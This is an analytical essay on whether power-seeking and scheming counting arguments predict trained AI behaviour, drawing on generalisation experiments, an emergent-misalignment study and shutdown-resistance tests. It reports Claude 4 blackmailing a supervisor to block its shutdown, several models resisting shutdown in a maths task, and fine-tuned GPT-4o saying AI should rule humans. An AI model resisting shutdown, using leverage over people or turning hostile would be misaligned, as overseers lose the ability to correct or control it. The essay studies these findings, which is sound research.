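The dispute predates Thorstad's 2026 papers. Turner himself criticized the equal-probability assumption in 2023, in comments under Krakovna and Kramar's post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) then discussed theorems of this family.

The exchange concerned a test that Rohin Shah had proposed for definitions of an AI system's "objective". A definition is *probable* if there is a good argument that the systems people build will have an objective in that sense. It is *predictive* if someone who knows that a system has such an objective, and has seen how it behaves on a limited set of training data, can predict significant aspects of its behaviour in new situations. Shah's example is whether a system will turn on its developers once it is able to succeed. He knew of no definition that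 anyone could confidently claim met both conditions.

Almost any system meets the weak definition of having a reward, which is behaving as if it were maximising one, because an observer can construct a reward to fit whatever the system does. Knowing that a system meets this definition therefore doesn't help predict its behaviour. A system that stored a goal and planned to achieve it in every situation would be much more predictable, but training may not produce systems like that. Assuming that all rewards consistent with training are equally likely makes the weak definition predictive, because it assigns a probability to each of those rewards. Whether the assumption is reasonable depends on whether those probabilities are right.

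Turner argued that training-consistent rewards are not equally likely, and used a maze experiment as evidence. A simulated mouse had trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the top-right five-by-five corner. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, it tended to go to that corner and sometimes to the cheese. A reward function that gives reward only for reaching the bottom-left square of a new maze is also consistent with the training, as are countless others that have nothing to do with cheese or the top right. If all these reward functions were equally likely, the behaviour the researchers saw would have been extremely improbable.

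A calculation with invented numbers shows how quickly such evidence builds up. Suppose each new maze has 100 squares, and the agent heads for whichever square its learned reward ranks highest. If every square is equally likely to rank highest, and the rewards in different mazes are unrelated, the agent heads for one of the 25 squares in the top-right corner in a quarter of mazes on average. The chance that it does so in ten mazes out of ten is about one in a million. Under a rival hypothesis that gives the corner an 80% chance each time, the chance is 11%. An analyst who was 99% confident in equal probability, and gave the rival hypothesis the other 1%, should now be less than 0.1% confident in equal probability.

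Turner hypothesised that an agent develops motivations related to obvious correlates of the rewards it received, such as cheese and the corner where the cheese used to be. He recorded a prediction along these lines before seeing how the agent generalised.

Krakovna agreed that the training-consistent set does not predict how a network will generalise, at least when the new states are entirely separate from the old ones. But she claimed that an analyst can predict power-seeking without predicting the goal behind it. In the three-room example, the analyst can't say which room the agent will choose but can expect it to choose a room. She also thought that Turner's hypothesis leads to the same conclusion, since the motivations he described are a kind of training-consistent goal and power-seeking goes along with many of the things that training rewards.

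Turner accepted that avoidance is predictive given the assumptions, but denied that the assumptions are probable. He still considered power-seeking reasonably likely, but thought this argument gave it little support. He has since outlined an argument that involves no counting. People will train AI systems to complete tasks reliably, many tasks involve gaining power, and repeated reinforcement of power-seeking actions may leave a system that values power for its own sake. Unlike Krakovna and Kramar's theorem, this argument does not depend on training leaving the reward underdetermined.

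### Does the agent need a reward inside it?

Turner also objected to describing goals as reward functions. In common training algorithms, the reward controls how the network's parameters change after each action, but the network need not store a copy of the reward or try to obtain it. Krakovna replied that she had taken the formalism from his power-seeking paper. Turner accepted much of the blame and wrote that he sometimes fantasised about retracting one or both of his papers on the subject.

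Another commenter, whom Krakovna addressed as Daniel, defended a purely behavioural reading, on which the theorem needs only an agent that acts consistently with some training-consistent reward. He argued that an agent can act optimally for a reward function without containing any component that represents it, just as momentum is conserved even if the objects are labelled with the wrong momentum. Krakovna agreed and said she had meant "internal representation" broadly, to include implicit representations of the features an agent favours.

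Turner answered that he was asking whether this description helps predict behaviour in advance. He did not deny that observers can apply it after the fact. Daniel's reading protects the theorem from the objection that networks contain no explicit reward, but it also turns the equal-probability assumption into a claim about how networks behave outside training, which experiments can test.

Krakovna and Turner also disagreed about language models. Krakovna said that the post assumed standard reinforcement learning and was not meant to cover them, although some version of the result might hold for models fine-tuned with reinforcement learning. Turner found no formal assumption that excluded fine-tuning until someone pointed out that fine-tuning normally includes a KL penalty, which penalizes a model for straying from the original model's output probabilities. Krakovna and Kramar's setting has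 no such penalty.

This is a substantial difference. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, compare training with a KL penalty to Bayesian updating, where the original model is the prior and the rewards are evidence. The best policy under the penalty gives each action a probability proportional to

(its probability in the original model) × exp(reward/β),

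where β sets the strength of the penalty. If the original model would comply with a shutdown request 90% of the time, and training supplies no reward that distinguishes complying from refusing, the formula leaves the probability at 90%. The three-room count gives 25%. A real network could still change its response to shutdown as a side effect of training on other things, so 90% is no guarantee. But the starting point is the original model's behaviour, with no reason to weight all the possible rewards equally.

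### The overfitting parallel

Belrose and Pope were responding to a different counting argument, about *scheming*, in which an AI system behaves well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. Joe Carlsmith, who had written a report on scheming, described the argument this way: many goals could lead a system to scheme, but performing well without scheming requires a fairly specific goal. There are therefore more possible schemers, so other things being equal, we should expect training to produce one.

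Belrose and Pope point out that the same reasoning implies that neural networks should never generalise. They give the example of a network trained on 992 problems in adding two numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million such problems, and the answer to each is one of 19,999 possible sums. A function that fits the training problems can give any of these sums for each of the remaining 99,999,008 problems. If we picked one of these functions at random, it would have about a 1 in 10⁴³ chance of answering ten further problems correctly. Yet networks trained on these problems do learn to solve new ones.

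The reasoning also implies that larger networks should generalise worse, because they can represent more functions. In practice, wider networks usually generalise better. Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but generalise badly, so an inability to represent them can't explain good generalisation. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to learn such functions. These networks reached nearly perfect training accuracy but scored below 53% on new examples, where guessing would score 50%. Ordinary training found a network that scored 98.5%, even though there were bad solutions nearby.

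The parallel applies directly to Krakovna and Kramar's assumption, because they too define a set by its fit to training and treat its members as equally likely. It also weakens Krakovna's reply to Turner. Someone who counted functions could likewise have predicted that the network would almost certainly give wrong answers, while granting that no one could predict which ones, and that prediction would have been false.

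The addition results show that training favors some of the functions that fit the training data over others, but not that it favors the one the designers want, so they don't establish that the agent will comply with shutdown. The new addition problems were of the same kind as the training problems, while Krakovna and Kramar's agent is in a state that shares nothing with its training. Belrose and Pope cite John Miller and colleagues, who found that training performance predicts performance very well on test sets that look fairly different, but a first encounter with an off switch might be more different still. A network can also consistently extend a pattern from its training that its designers did not intend, as the mouse did when it went to the corner.

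### The principle of indifference

Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the *principle of indifference*, which assigns equal probability to every possible outcome when there is no reason to favour any of them. They argue that it works for dice because people make dice so that each face is equally likely to come up. Applying it to the angles at which a die might come to rest would imply that dice often balance on a corner. If an analyst divides the possibilities into "it happens" and "it doesn't", the principle gives every event a probability of 50%.

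Bertrand's paradox, which they mention in a note, is a classic example of the problem. Suppose someone draws a random chord, a straight line joining two points on a circle. What is the probability that the chord is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle?

| What the analyst treats as equally likely | Probability | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Every position of the two endpoints | 1/3 | With one end at a corner of the triangle, the other must fall on the opposite third of the circle |
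| Every distance from the centre | 1/2 | The chord must pass within half a radius of the centre |
| Every position of the chord's midpoint | 1/4 | The midpoint must lie in a disc with half the radius and so a quarter of the area |

Nothing in the question favours one of these answers. An analyst has to know how someone draws the chord.

The three-room example has the same problem, even without negative rewards. Three analysts who all claim to know nothing about what the agent wants could give shutdown very different probabilities. At γ = 0.9, one might treat every reward per step from 0 to 1 as equally likely for each of the four options, which gives shutdown a probability of 0.025%. Another might treat every total return from 0 to 10 as equally likely for each option, which gives 25%. A third might count only two options, staying on and shutting down, and treat every total return from 0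 to 10 as equally likely for each, which gives 50%.

Krakovna and Kramar avoid part of this difficulty, because their bound compares only rearrangements of the same rewards. But they have to choose what to rearrange, and they choose rewards per step, while the second and third analysts chose differently. Thorstad suggests one way to make "equally likely" precise when there are infinitely many reward functions: set limits on the rewards and round them, so that the set becomes finite. The reward functions can then be counted, but an analyst could just as well round the total returns and count those.

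The philosopher Michael Huemer has proposed a restriction on the principle of indifference. If one quantity explains another, an analyst should spread probability evenly over the explanatory one and derive the other's probabilities from it. Belrose and Pope do not accept this, but they think many people who worry about scheming implicitly rely on something like it. These people picture an AI system with a "goal slot" whose contents direct everything else it does, so that goals explain behaviour. Belrose and Pope doubt that training produces such systems. A planner that could pursue any goal would have to keep a lot of information that is useless for its current goal, and networks trained as a whole for a task usually do better than networks assembled from reusable parts.

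Huemer's restriction is hard to reconcile with Daniel's defence of the theorem. If a reward function only summarises the agent's behaviour, it does not explain that behaviour, so the restriction rules out spreading probability evenly over rewards. The restriction might allow this if the reward is a component inside the agent, but Turner doubts whether networks contain such a component. Even if they do, training determines its contents, so by Huemer's reasoning the analyst should start with the training process.

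Belrose and Pope also argue that an internal objective may be a poor guide to what a system does. They imagine a hospital planner that uses a language model to generate many possible plans and picks the one that a second network rates as least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. As the planner considers more plans, they expect it to find ones that exploit quirks in the rating, such as having staff clean the operating room endlessly and never operate. They do not expect it to blackmail the hospital into cancelling all surgery, although that would also serve the objective. If they are right, an agent could contain a reward that favours staying on and still do nothing effective to prevent being switched off. This objection is to the theorem's assumption that the agent acts optimally in the new state, and it would apply even if all the rewards were equally likely.

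### Counting functions and counting programs

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who has made a counting argument about deceptive AI, agreed that counting functions is never sound, but said that his own argument counted the programs or parameter settings that produce a function. The difference is large because some functions have many more programs than others. Suppose all programs are 10 bits long. A function that takes 3 bits to specify leaves 7 bits free, so 2⁷ = 128 programs compute it. A function that takes 9 bits leaves 1 bit free, so 2 programs compute it. The two functions are equally likely if we pick a function at random, but the simpler one is 64 times as likely if we pick a program at random.

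This change removes much of the overfitting problem. About two trillion functions agree with addition everywhere except on a single problem outside the training set. If a program computes one of them by adding an exception to ordinary addition, it needs about 27 bits to identify the problem and 15 bits for the wrong answer. With only these bits counted, each such function has 1/2⁴² of the weight of ordinary addition, and all two trillion together have less than half its weight. The instruction that introduces the exception takes more bits, which reduces their share further.

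A counting argument that weights programs this way can therefore be consistent with the fact that networks generalise. But reaching a conclusion about scheming or shutdown also requires showing that the programs with unwanted goals outweigh the others. Turner replied that for neural networks, this means estimating what share of possible parameter settings leads to scheming, which is much harder than counting functions. Hubinger acknowledged that it is difficult to connect such low-level facts about networks to high-level properties like deception.

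Krakovna and Kramar's theorem gives every reward function equal weight, no matter how many parameter settings would produce it. They therefore can't use Hubinger's defence unless they change the prior. A weighted version of the theorem would allow w to be greater than 1, but it would guarantee little when the weights are unknown, as the simplicity bound in the previous section shows.

Carlsmith defends a weaker argument, which he calls a hazy version. He argues that because there are many ways to end up with a schemer, we should give the possibility substantial weight until we have evidence about what training favours. He prefers this to the strict step from "there are more schemers" to "training will probably produce one", because training might favour the less numerous kind. He gives the example of Bob, who went to a restaurant in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican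 ones and one Indian one. Someone who knows nothing about Bob's tastes should take seriously the possibility that he ate Chinese food.

Carlsmith accepts that the same reasoning would once have given substantial weight to overfitting, and he doesn't think this would have been unreasonable before there was evidence. He thinks critics should answer the argument by identifying what training favors and showing that schemers lack it. If training favors simple functions, for instance, the question becomes whether scheming is simple. He also asks critics of indifference how they would reason about a murder in a town of a thousand people if they had no clues. Most people would give each resident a low probability, even though no one designed the town to make each resident equally likely to be the murderer.

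Carlsmith's defence supports treating shutdown avoidance as a serious possibility, but not Krakovna and Kramar's bound of n/(n + 1). In the restaurant example, strict counting gives Chinese food a probability of 1,000/1,101, or 91%, while he claims only that the probability is substantial. Evidence about training also weakens his argument much more easily than we would expect from the theorem applied to a hundred rooms, just as the number of Chinese restaurants hardly matters if Bob has a passion for Mexican food.

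### Prediction without knowing the goal

These objections all concern how to assign probabilities to an agent's goals. Tarsney thinks that without substantive information about those goals, knowing that power is useful may have limited value for predicting what the agent will do, because it can be unclear which option gives it more power.

Our own example, with two doors and six possible outcomes, shows why. Behind the left door, the agent can choose either of two outcomes. Behind the right door, it can aim for any of the other four, but it gets the one it aims for only half the time and otherwise gets one of the remaining three at random. The right door gives the agent more outcomes to choose from but less control over which one it gets.

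| The agent's goal | Prefers left | Prefers right | Indifferent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One outcome is worth 1, the other five 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Five outcomes are worth 1, the other one 0 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |

The fractions assume that the odd outcome is equally likely to be any of the six. A demanding agent, satisfied by only one outcome, usually wants the door with more choice. An easily satisfied agent, satisfied by all but one, never prefers that door, because the left door always lets it avoid the bad outcome. Both rows have symmetric priors, so knowing only that the prior is symmetric isn't enough to tell which door an agent will probably choose.

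The difficulty disappears when one option gives complete control. If a third door let the agent bring about any of the six outcomes with certainty, going through it would be at least as good as going through either of the others, whatever the agent wanted. Tarsney expects power to be a better guide in cases like this.

Staying on is at least as good as shutting down for every possible goal if the agent can always switch itself off later and doesn't care about the delay or anything that happens in the meantime. This conclusion needs no prior over rewards, but it fails if each step of staying on reduces the agent's total reward, as it does when rewards are negative. It also allows the agent to be indifferent between staying on and shutting down, so the analyst still needs a prior to say how many agents would strictly prefer to stay on.

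## Which goals do trained systems show outside training?

An analyst can estimate part of the missing prior by training many networks on the same data, each from different random parameters, and recording how often training reaches each solution. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) reports this experiment for networks that classify images and text. The paper examines whether the training procedure selects the solution, or whether most of the selection comes from how a network's parameters map to its behaviour, a mapping that is fixed before training starts.

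### What training finds and what chance finds

In their main experiment, the researchers trained a network to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones using 10,000 images, then recorded its answers on 100 further images. They counted two networks as having learned the same function if the networks agreed on all 100. Each of these 100 images can get one of two labels, so 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) functions fit the training images perfectly and differ only on the further images.

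For each function, they compared two probabilities. The first is the share of training runs that end at that function, when each run starts from random parameters and stops as soon as the network gets every training image right. The second is the probability that parameters drawn at random, without any training, produce that function, counting only draws that get every training image right.

Suppose only three functions fit the data, and random parameters produce them with probabilities of 0.006, 0.003 and 0.001. The second procedure then gives them 60%, 30% and 10%, because it discards all other functions and keeps the ratios among these three. The equal-probability assumption would give them a third each. No one could run this procedure directly on 10,000 images, because almost no random network would fit them all, so the researchers approximated it with a Gaussian process, a statistical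 model that very wide random networks resemble.

They drew a million samples from each procedure. A few tens of functions made up 90% of each sample, and they were the same functions in both. If all 10³⁰ functions were equally likely, no function should have turned up twice. For these common functions, their probabilities under the two procedures typically agreed to within a factor of ten. The trained networks got 1.88% of the new images wrong on average, and the randomly drawn ones 1.61%. A function picked with equal probability from all 10³⁰ would get half wrong on average, and only about one function in 10²⁵ makes three mistakes or fewer.

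This supports Hubinger's suggestion that a counting argument should count parameter settings rather than functions. At least for these tasks, a function's share of parameter space predicts fairly well how often training produces it.

Agreement to within a factor of ten is enough to explain why networks generalise, because the functions' probabilities differ by many powers of ten. It is less helpful for predicting shutdown. In the three-room example, if rewards that favour shutdown can be ten times as likely as their counterparts, the guaranteed probability of avoiding shutdown falls from 75% to 23%. Mingard and colleagues also found that changing the optimiser (the rule for adjusting parameters during training) or the number of images it processes at once shifted the probabilities slightly but measurably.

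The 100 new images also came from the same collection as the training images, so the experiment, like the addition example, measures only which functions training selects when the new cases resemble the old ones. Functions with many errors are so rare that they never appeared in the training runs, and the researchers could only conjecture that training follows the same pattern for them.

### A preference for simple functions

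Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, asked what the favoured functions have in common. They used a much smaller problem, in which the input is seven binary digits and the output is one. They trained a network on 64 of the 128 possible inputs and tested it on the other 64, so 2⁶⁴ functions, or about 2 × 10¹⁹, fit any one training set. They compared the network with a learner that picks uniformly at random among the functions that fit. This learner applies the equal-probability assumption, and it did no better than chance.

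To measure a function's complexity, K, they wrote out its 128 outputs in a row and recorded how far a standard compression method could shorten them. A function that always outputs 0 compresses to almost nothing, while a function with no pattern hardly compresses. With each extra bit of complexity, the number of functions roughly doubles, but in ordinary networks the probability that random parameters produce any particular function roughly halves. The two effects cancel, so a random network is about as likely to produce a complex function as a simple one.

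The table shows why the cancellation must be nearly exact. The last column uses a slightly weaker preference for simplicity, with illustrative weights.

| Complexity K | Number of functions, 2^K | Total weight if each has 2^(−K) | Total weight if each has 2^(−0.8K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 | 4 |
| 50 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 1 | 1,024 |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 1 | 1,048,576 |

With the weaker preference, each simple function is still far more likely than each complex one, but there are so many complex functions that the network almost always learns one of them.

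The researchers deliberately weakened the bias towards simple functions in one type of network by drawing its starting parameters from a wider range. They estimated that the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function in the altered network. Even so, it mostly produced complex functions, and it generalised much worse than the ordinary network when the correct answer followed a simple rule. Earlier studies had found the same bias but could not vary it much, which left open whether some other property explained the networks' success.

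Both networks did badly when the correct answer followed a complicated rule. No learner does better than any other when performance is averaged over every possible rule. A preference for simplicity helps because the data people train networks on usually have simple patterns, and that preference would hurt performance if they didn't.

### Why the simplest goal may lose

The experiments don't support the claim that an agent will learn the simplest goal that fits its training. If the claim were true, an analyst could predict the agent's response to an off switch by listing the candidate goals and finding the one with the shortest description. It is difficult to choose a programming language in which to measure length, but that is not the only problem with the claim.

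A flat distribution over complexity gives the simplest function a higher probability than any other single function, but not a high probability. If functions at ten levels of complexity fit the data and each level has the same total probability, the simplest level gets only a tenth of the probability. In the seven-digit experiment, a thousand training runs from different starting parameters led to many different functions. Under the ordinary bias toward simplicity, the most common function was typically simpler than the correct rule, so the network could also err by learning a function that was too simple.

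Training data rule out many of the functions a system could learn. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs gets all m randomly chosen training examples right with probability of about (1 − ε)^m. If it is wrong on 10% of inputs, it gets 64 examples right with probability 0.9⁶⁴, or about 0.12%. But if no training example contains an off switch, the data can't rule out a function that is wrong only when one is present.

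The complexity in these experiments is also that of a function from inputs to outputs, which for an agent is its policy. A simple reward can require a complicated policy. The reward "1 for checkmate, 0 otherwise" takes one line to write, but no one has managed to write down a perfect way of playing chess. A very simple policy, such as "always turn left", might also be optimal under an elaborate reward function. A preference for simple policies could therefore lead training to favor a reward whose optimal policy is simple over the simplest reward.

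Mingard and colleagues expect that simplicity is only part of the explanation, because training adds biases of its own, particularly by shaping which features a network learns. They suggest that much of the recent progress of language models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases of this kind.

### The coin and the end of the level

The best-known evidence from reinforcement learning comes from small game-playing agents. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents in games where two goals led to the same behaviour, then changed the games so that the goals required different behaviour and observed which one the agents pursued. The networks are tiny by current standards, so the experiments are now mostly useful as controlled demonstrations.

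In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin gives the only reward, 10 points, and ends the game. In training, the coin was always against the wall at the right-hand end. Agents trained by default on 100,000 program-generated levels, so they could not succeed by memorising a route. In test levels with the coin elsewhere, they still avoided the obstacles competently but generally ran past the coin to the end.

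An agent that ignores the coin will still sometimes bump into it. The researchers calculated how often an agent would miss the coin if the coin were invisible, and found that their agent missed it somewhat less often. The coin therefore had some influence on the agent's behavior even when every training level had put it at the end.

They then trained more agents, moving the coin to a random place in a small share of the training levels. Moving the coin in only 2% of levels made the agents far more likely to pursue it in the test, and moving it in more levels made this more likely still.

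The coin was moved in 2,000 of the 100,000 levels. An agent could have fitted those by learning to chase the coin in levels that looked like one of the 2,000 and to run to the end in all others. There are vast numbers of such policies, so under the equal-probability assumption training would be far more likely to produce one of them than the policy of chasing the coin everywhere. Training produced something much closer to chasing the coin everywhere, as a preference for simple functions would suggest. But the experimenters knew which two goals to separate, and moving the coin in 2,000 levels would not have revealed a preference for, say, coins over gems.

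Even in the original agent, it is not obvious what to call the learned reward. The training method uses two networks with a shared base. The *actor* chooses moves, and the *critic* estimates how much reward is still to come, which helps train the actor. The researchers showed the critic 950 images from different points in CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. Its estimates were much higher near the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference.

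They next made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, where the rewarded coin used to be, so an actor that followed the critic's estimates would have stopped there. Instead, the actor went through the wall and kept moving right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall. An analyst who had inspected the system and taken the critic's estimates for the agent's goal would have predicted its behaviour wrongly.

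### Corners, colours and keys

The same researchers trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top-right corner of a maze. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the agent went to the corner. They then let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner and enlarged the region from one training run to the next. Agents trained with larger regions were better at finding cheese in the rest of the maze, but they kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

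This correction was much slower than the one in CoinRun. A plausible explanation is that heading for the corner still brought the agent close to the cheese, so it lost little reward by doing so. In the CoinRun levels with a moved coin, an agent that ran to the end could miss the reward altogether. If this explanation is right, the number of varied training examples matters less than how much reward an agent loses on them by pursuing the wrong goal.

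In another maze experiment, the goal during training was a yellow diagonal line in a random place. In the test, the agent had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the yellow gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, excluding those in which the red line blocked the way. "Go to yellow things" and "go to diagonal lines" are equally short in English, and the training reward favours neither. The network's way of processing images evidently made colour the easier feature to use, and probably no one could have predicted this from the set of training-consistent rewards.

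The 102 trials measure how consistently one agent prefers yellow, not how often training produces such an agent. An analyst's prior describes the second quantity, so the relevant sample size is the number of separate training runs. Langosco and colleagues report that the behaviour in each of their experiments was the same across several runs with different random starts, so it was not peculiar to one set of starting parameters.

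In a last experiment, the agent collected keys and used them to open chests, and only opening a chest earned a reward. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so collecting every key helped it earn rewards. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless and the detour delayed its reward. It occasionally tried to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen that showed how many keys it was carrying.

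An agent that wanted only keys would have no reason to open a chest, so a pure reward for keys is not training-consistent in Krakovna and Kramar's sense, which requires exactly optimal behaviour. The agent seems to have learned something between a pure reward for keys and the training reward, which was good enough for training. It had also come to pursue keys beyond the point where they helped it open chests. Turner's alternative argument about power relies on the same process, though valuing keys in a small maze is very different from valuing power.

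Langosco and colleagues proposed a way to test whether an agent that ignores the cheese is pursuing any goal at all. The test compares the probability that a path came from an agent heading for some square, with every square equally likely in advance, with the probability that it came from a "device", a fixed rule that picks a move from what is directly in front. They tried the test on paths they had constructed in a 20-by-20 grid. The probability of an agent was 0.9999 for a path that led reliably to the old location of the goal and 0.07 for one that wandered randomly. The equal weights on squares are not a problem here, because the test uses behaviour in the new situation and a few dozen moves outweigh almost any prior, whereas Krakovna and Kramar need their prior before the agent has moved.

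### Inside a maze network

The maze experiment that Turner cited against Krakovna and Kramar used one of these networks, trained with cheese in the top-right five-by-five region. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, including Turner, examined the network in detail in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023). They ran it in about 5,000 mazes, each with a fork where one path led to the cheese and the other to the corner.

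The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes, so always predicting "cheese" would have been right that often. A simple statistical model was right 82.4% of the time, which removes more than a third of the errors. It used the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner and the distance from the fork to the cheese, measured both in a straight line and in steps. The network's choice was therefore partly predictable, although much of it remained unexplained.

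Even when the number of steps was the same, the network was more likely to go for the cheese if it was closer to the fork in a straight line. The most natural description of the network as a reward maximiser does not predict this. Suppose the network gets c for reaching the cheese after n steps and r for reaching the corner after m steps. It should then go for the cheese whenever cγⁿ is greater than rγᵐ, and this rule does not include straight-line distance. It should treat cheese 20 steps away the same whether the cheese is just behind a wall or on the far side of the maze. A more complicated reward function could fit the behaviour, but only after the fact, as Turner had objected. The researchers found mostly similar patterns in more than a dozen other networks trained with cheese in different regions.

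They also looked for where the network represents the cheese's location. About halfway through, the network represents the maze as 128 grids of numbers, called channels. The researchers visually identified eleven channels whose values were high where the cheese was. To check that the network used these channels, they replaced their values with values computed for a different maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, the swap changed the network's preferred move at the fork in 40% of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place, the swap changed the move in 11%. The channels therefore mainly carry the cheese's location, with a little other information.

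By changing one number in one channel, out of 32,768 numbers at that stage of the network, the researchers could often send the mouse to a square they chose. They measured control by the average probability of each correct move along the route to that square. In small mazes, this was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. The probability of completing a whole route is lower. At 0.695 per move, ten correct moves in a row have a probability of about 3%. Moving the cheese worked better than either edit, which suggests that the network also tracks the cheese in ways the researchers had not found. They couldn't steer the mouse to some squares at all.

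Turner and Daniel had disagreed about whether an agent needs an internal representation of its reward. This network does have an internal representation of something it pursues, and editing that representation can redirect the network. But it represents the cheese's location, and whether the mouse goes there depends on the rest of the network and the layout of the maze. No one found a component that assigns values to outcomes and could be used to predict the mouse's choice in a new maze.

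### Narrow training and broad effects in language models

Training can change a language model's behavior more broadly than anyone intended. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests paired with answers whose code contained security flaws that the answers did not mention. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about a fifth of the time, including that AI systems should rule over humans. The original model gave no such answers. Researchers call this effect *emergent misalignment*.

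The training data fit both a model that writes insecure code but is otherwise normal and a model that is generally ill-disposed towards its users. In a control experiment, the users in the training data asked for insecure code for a computer security class, and training on the same kind of code did not have the broad effect. This suggests that the model had learned from what the code implied about its author.

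Anna Soligo, Edward Turner (not the Turner of the power-seeking theorems) and colleagues later compared the broad and narrow solutions directly. They fine-tuned smaller models on bad medical advice and got broadly misaligned ones. To get a model that gave bad advice only about medicine, they had to add a penalty for changing its behaviour on other subjects. The broad solution fitted the data better for a parameter change of the same size, and its fit worsened less when they changed the parameters at random. When they removed the penalty and continued training, the narrow model drifted towards the broad solution.

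Both measurements fit the earlier results on random parameters. If a solution needs only a small change and survives disturbance, many nearby parameter settings behave the same way, so it should take up a larger share of the parameter space that training can easily reach. For a model that already has a general notion of bad advice, learning to "give bad advice" may take a smaller change than learning to "give bad advice about medicine and good advice about everything else."

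These results support Thorstad's claim that language models carry features from familiar situations to new ones, and count against treating the rewards in new situations as unrelated to those in training. They give less support to his expectation that what carries over will be benign. Before fine-tuning, the model had learned from a great deal of ordinary text and helpful conversation, yet a few thousand narrow examples changed its answers on distant subjects. Still, four fifths of its answers to the selected questions were not misaligned, so it would be wrong to say the model acquired one harmful goal that it pursued everywhere.

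### Shutdown tests

Researchers have also put language models in situations where they could avoid being shut down. In a test by Aengus Lynch and colleagues (2025) that Thorstad describes, Claude 4 could work out from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

Thorstad considers a 2026 study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues the most comprehensive so far. They gave thirteen models maths problems to fetch one at a time by running a command. Partway through, the model saw a message that the next use of the command would run a script to shut it down. The researchers counted the model as resisting if it still answered later problems. In Thorstad's account, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

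When the researchers then told the models to comply with shutdown requests, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Thorstad also gives Grok 4's results under two stronger instructions. The table converts each percentage into the advantage of resisting for the noisy agent described earlier, whose odds of choosing an action grow exponentially with its value. This conversion is original to this report.

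| Instruction to Grok 4 about shutdown | Resisted | Implied advantage of resisting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88–95% | 2.0 to 2.9 |
| Comply with requests to shut down | 72% | 0.9 |
| Comply even if this interrupts the current task | 67% | 0.7 |
| Shutdown takes priority over literally any other instruction | 2% | −3.9 |

The percentages make the second instruction look like a small improvement on the first and the third like a complete change. The implied values show the same pattern, since saying that shutdown may interrupt the task moved the balance by about 0.2 and saying that it outranks every other instruction moved it by about 4.6. The instruction to solve the problems evidently still counted in the model as a reason to continue until the experimenters stated explicitly which instruction came first.

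Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of DeepMind's interpretability team, investigated an earlier version of this resistance to shutdown in 2025. According to Thorstad, they strengthened the shutdown request to three leading models by telling them how to shut themselves down, which was to keep asking for the next task, and resistance disappeared entirely. It also disappeared when they told the models that the reason for the shutdown was that a more capable system would replace them and they would be wiped out.

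### Learned goals or unclear instructions?

A model that skips the shutdown script in the basic test might do so for at least three reasons. It might value staying on. It might value finishing the problems and avoid shutdown because it would prevent that, as instrumental convergence predicts. Or it might be trying to do what it was asked and have concluded that the user wanted all the problems solved. All three lead to the same behaviour when the instructions leave unclear whether finishing the problems or allowing shutdown matters more, so a resistance rate of 95% in that condition is no evidence for one reason over another.

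Changing the instructions partly distinguishes the three explanations. A model that valued staying on would have little reason to stop resisting because the user phrased the request more clearly. A message saying that it was about to be wiped out would give it more reason to resist, yet that message eliminated the resistance. A model that valued finished maths problems for their own sake should also have kept resisting, since a clear shutdown request still leaves the remaining problems unfinished. Only the third explanation, that the instructions were ambiguous, predicts that resistance will depend so heavily on wording. For GPT-5, o3 and the models that Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested, the behaviour is therefore better evidence of ambiguous instructions than of a learned goal that conflicts with shutdown.

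Grok 4's behavior is harder to explain this way. An instruction to comply even if it interrupts the task leaves little doubt about what the user wants, yet the model still resisted in two thirds of runs. It may have put more weight on completing tasks than the other models did, or it may not have understood that fetching the next problem was the way to comply. Adding the clarification Rajamanoharan and Nanda used would help distinguish these two explanations.

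Thorstad gives four reasons not to infer much about catastrophic risk from the study by Schlatter and colleagues. The task involved no significant harm, the evidence comes from one study of one task, the problem lay largely with one model that researchers already considered unusually risky, and clearer instructions can weaken the effect. He suggests that the results for the other twelve models might even count against widespread resistance. This seems too generous to two of those models, GPT-5 and o3, which resisted in most runs unless told to allow shutdown. People who deploy agents will not always remember to include that instruction. But he is right that a failure one sentence can fix is a different kind of problem from a goal that persists despite clear instructions.

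The clarified tests also cover only part of what Thorstad requires of a safe agent. He asks that it shut down on request, and separately that it not try to prevent such requests. The maths test concerns the first requirement. The blackmail test concerns the second, because the model acted to stop a supervisor from going ahead with a plan. No one had asked it to shut down, so an unclear request can't explain its behaviour. The behaviour might still have depended on other details of the scenario, such as how the emails made blackmail an obvious thing to try, and a single case is weak evidence of how often a model would do this in real use.

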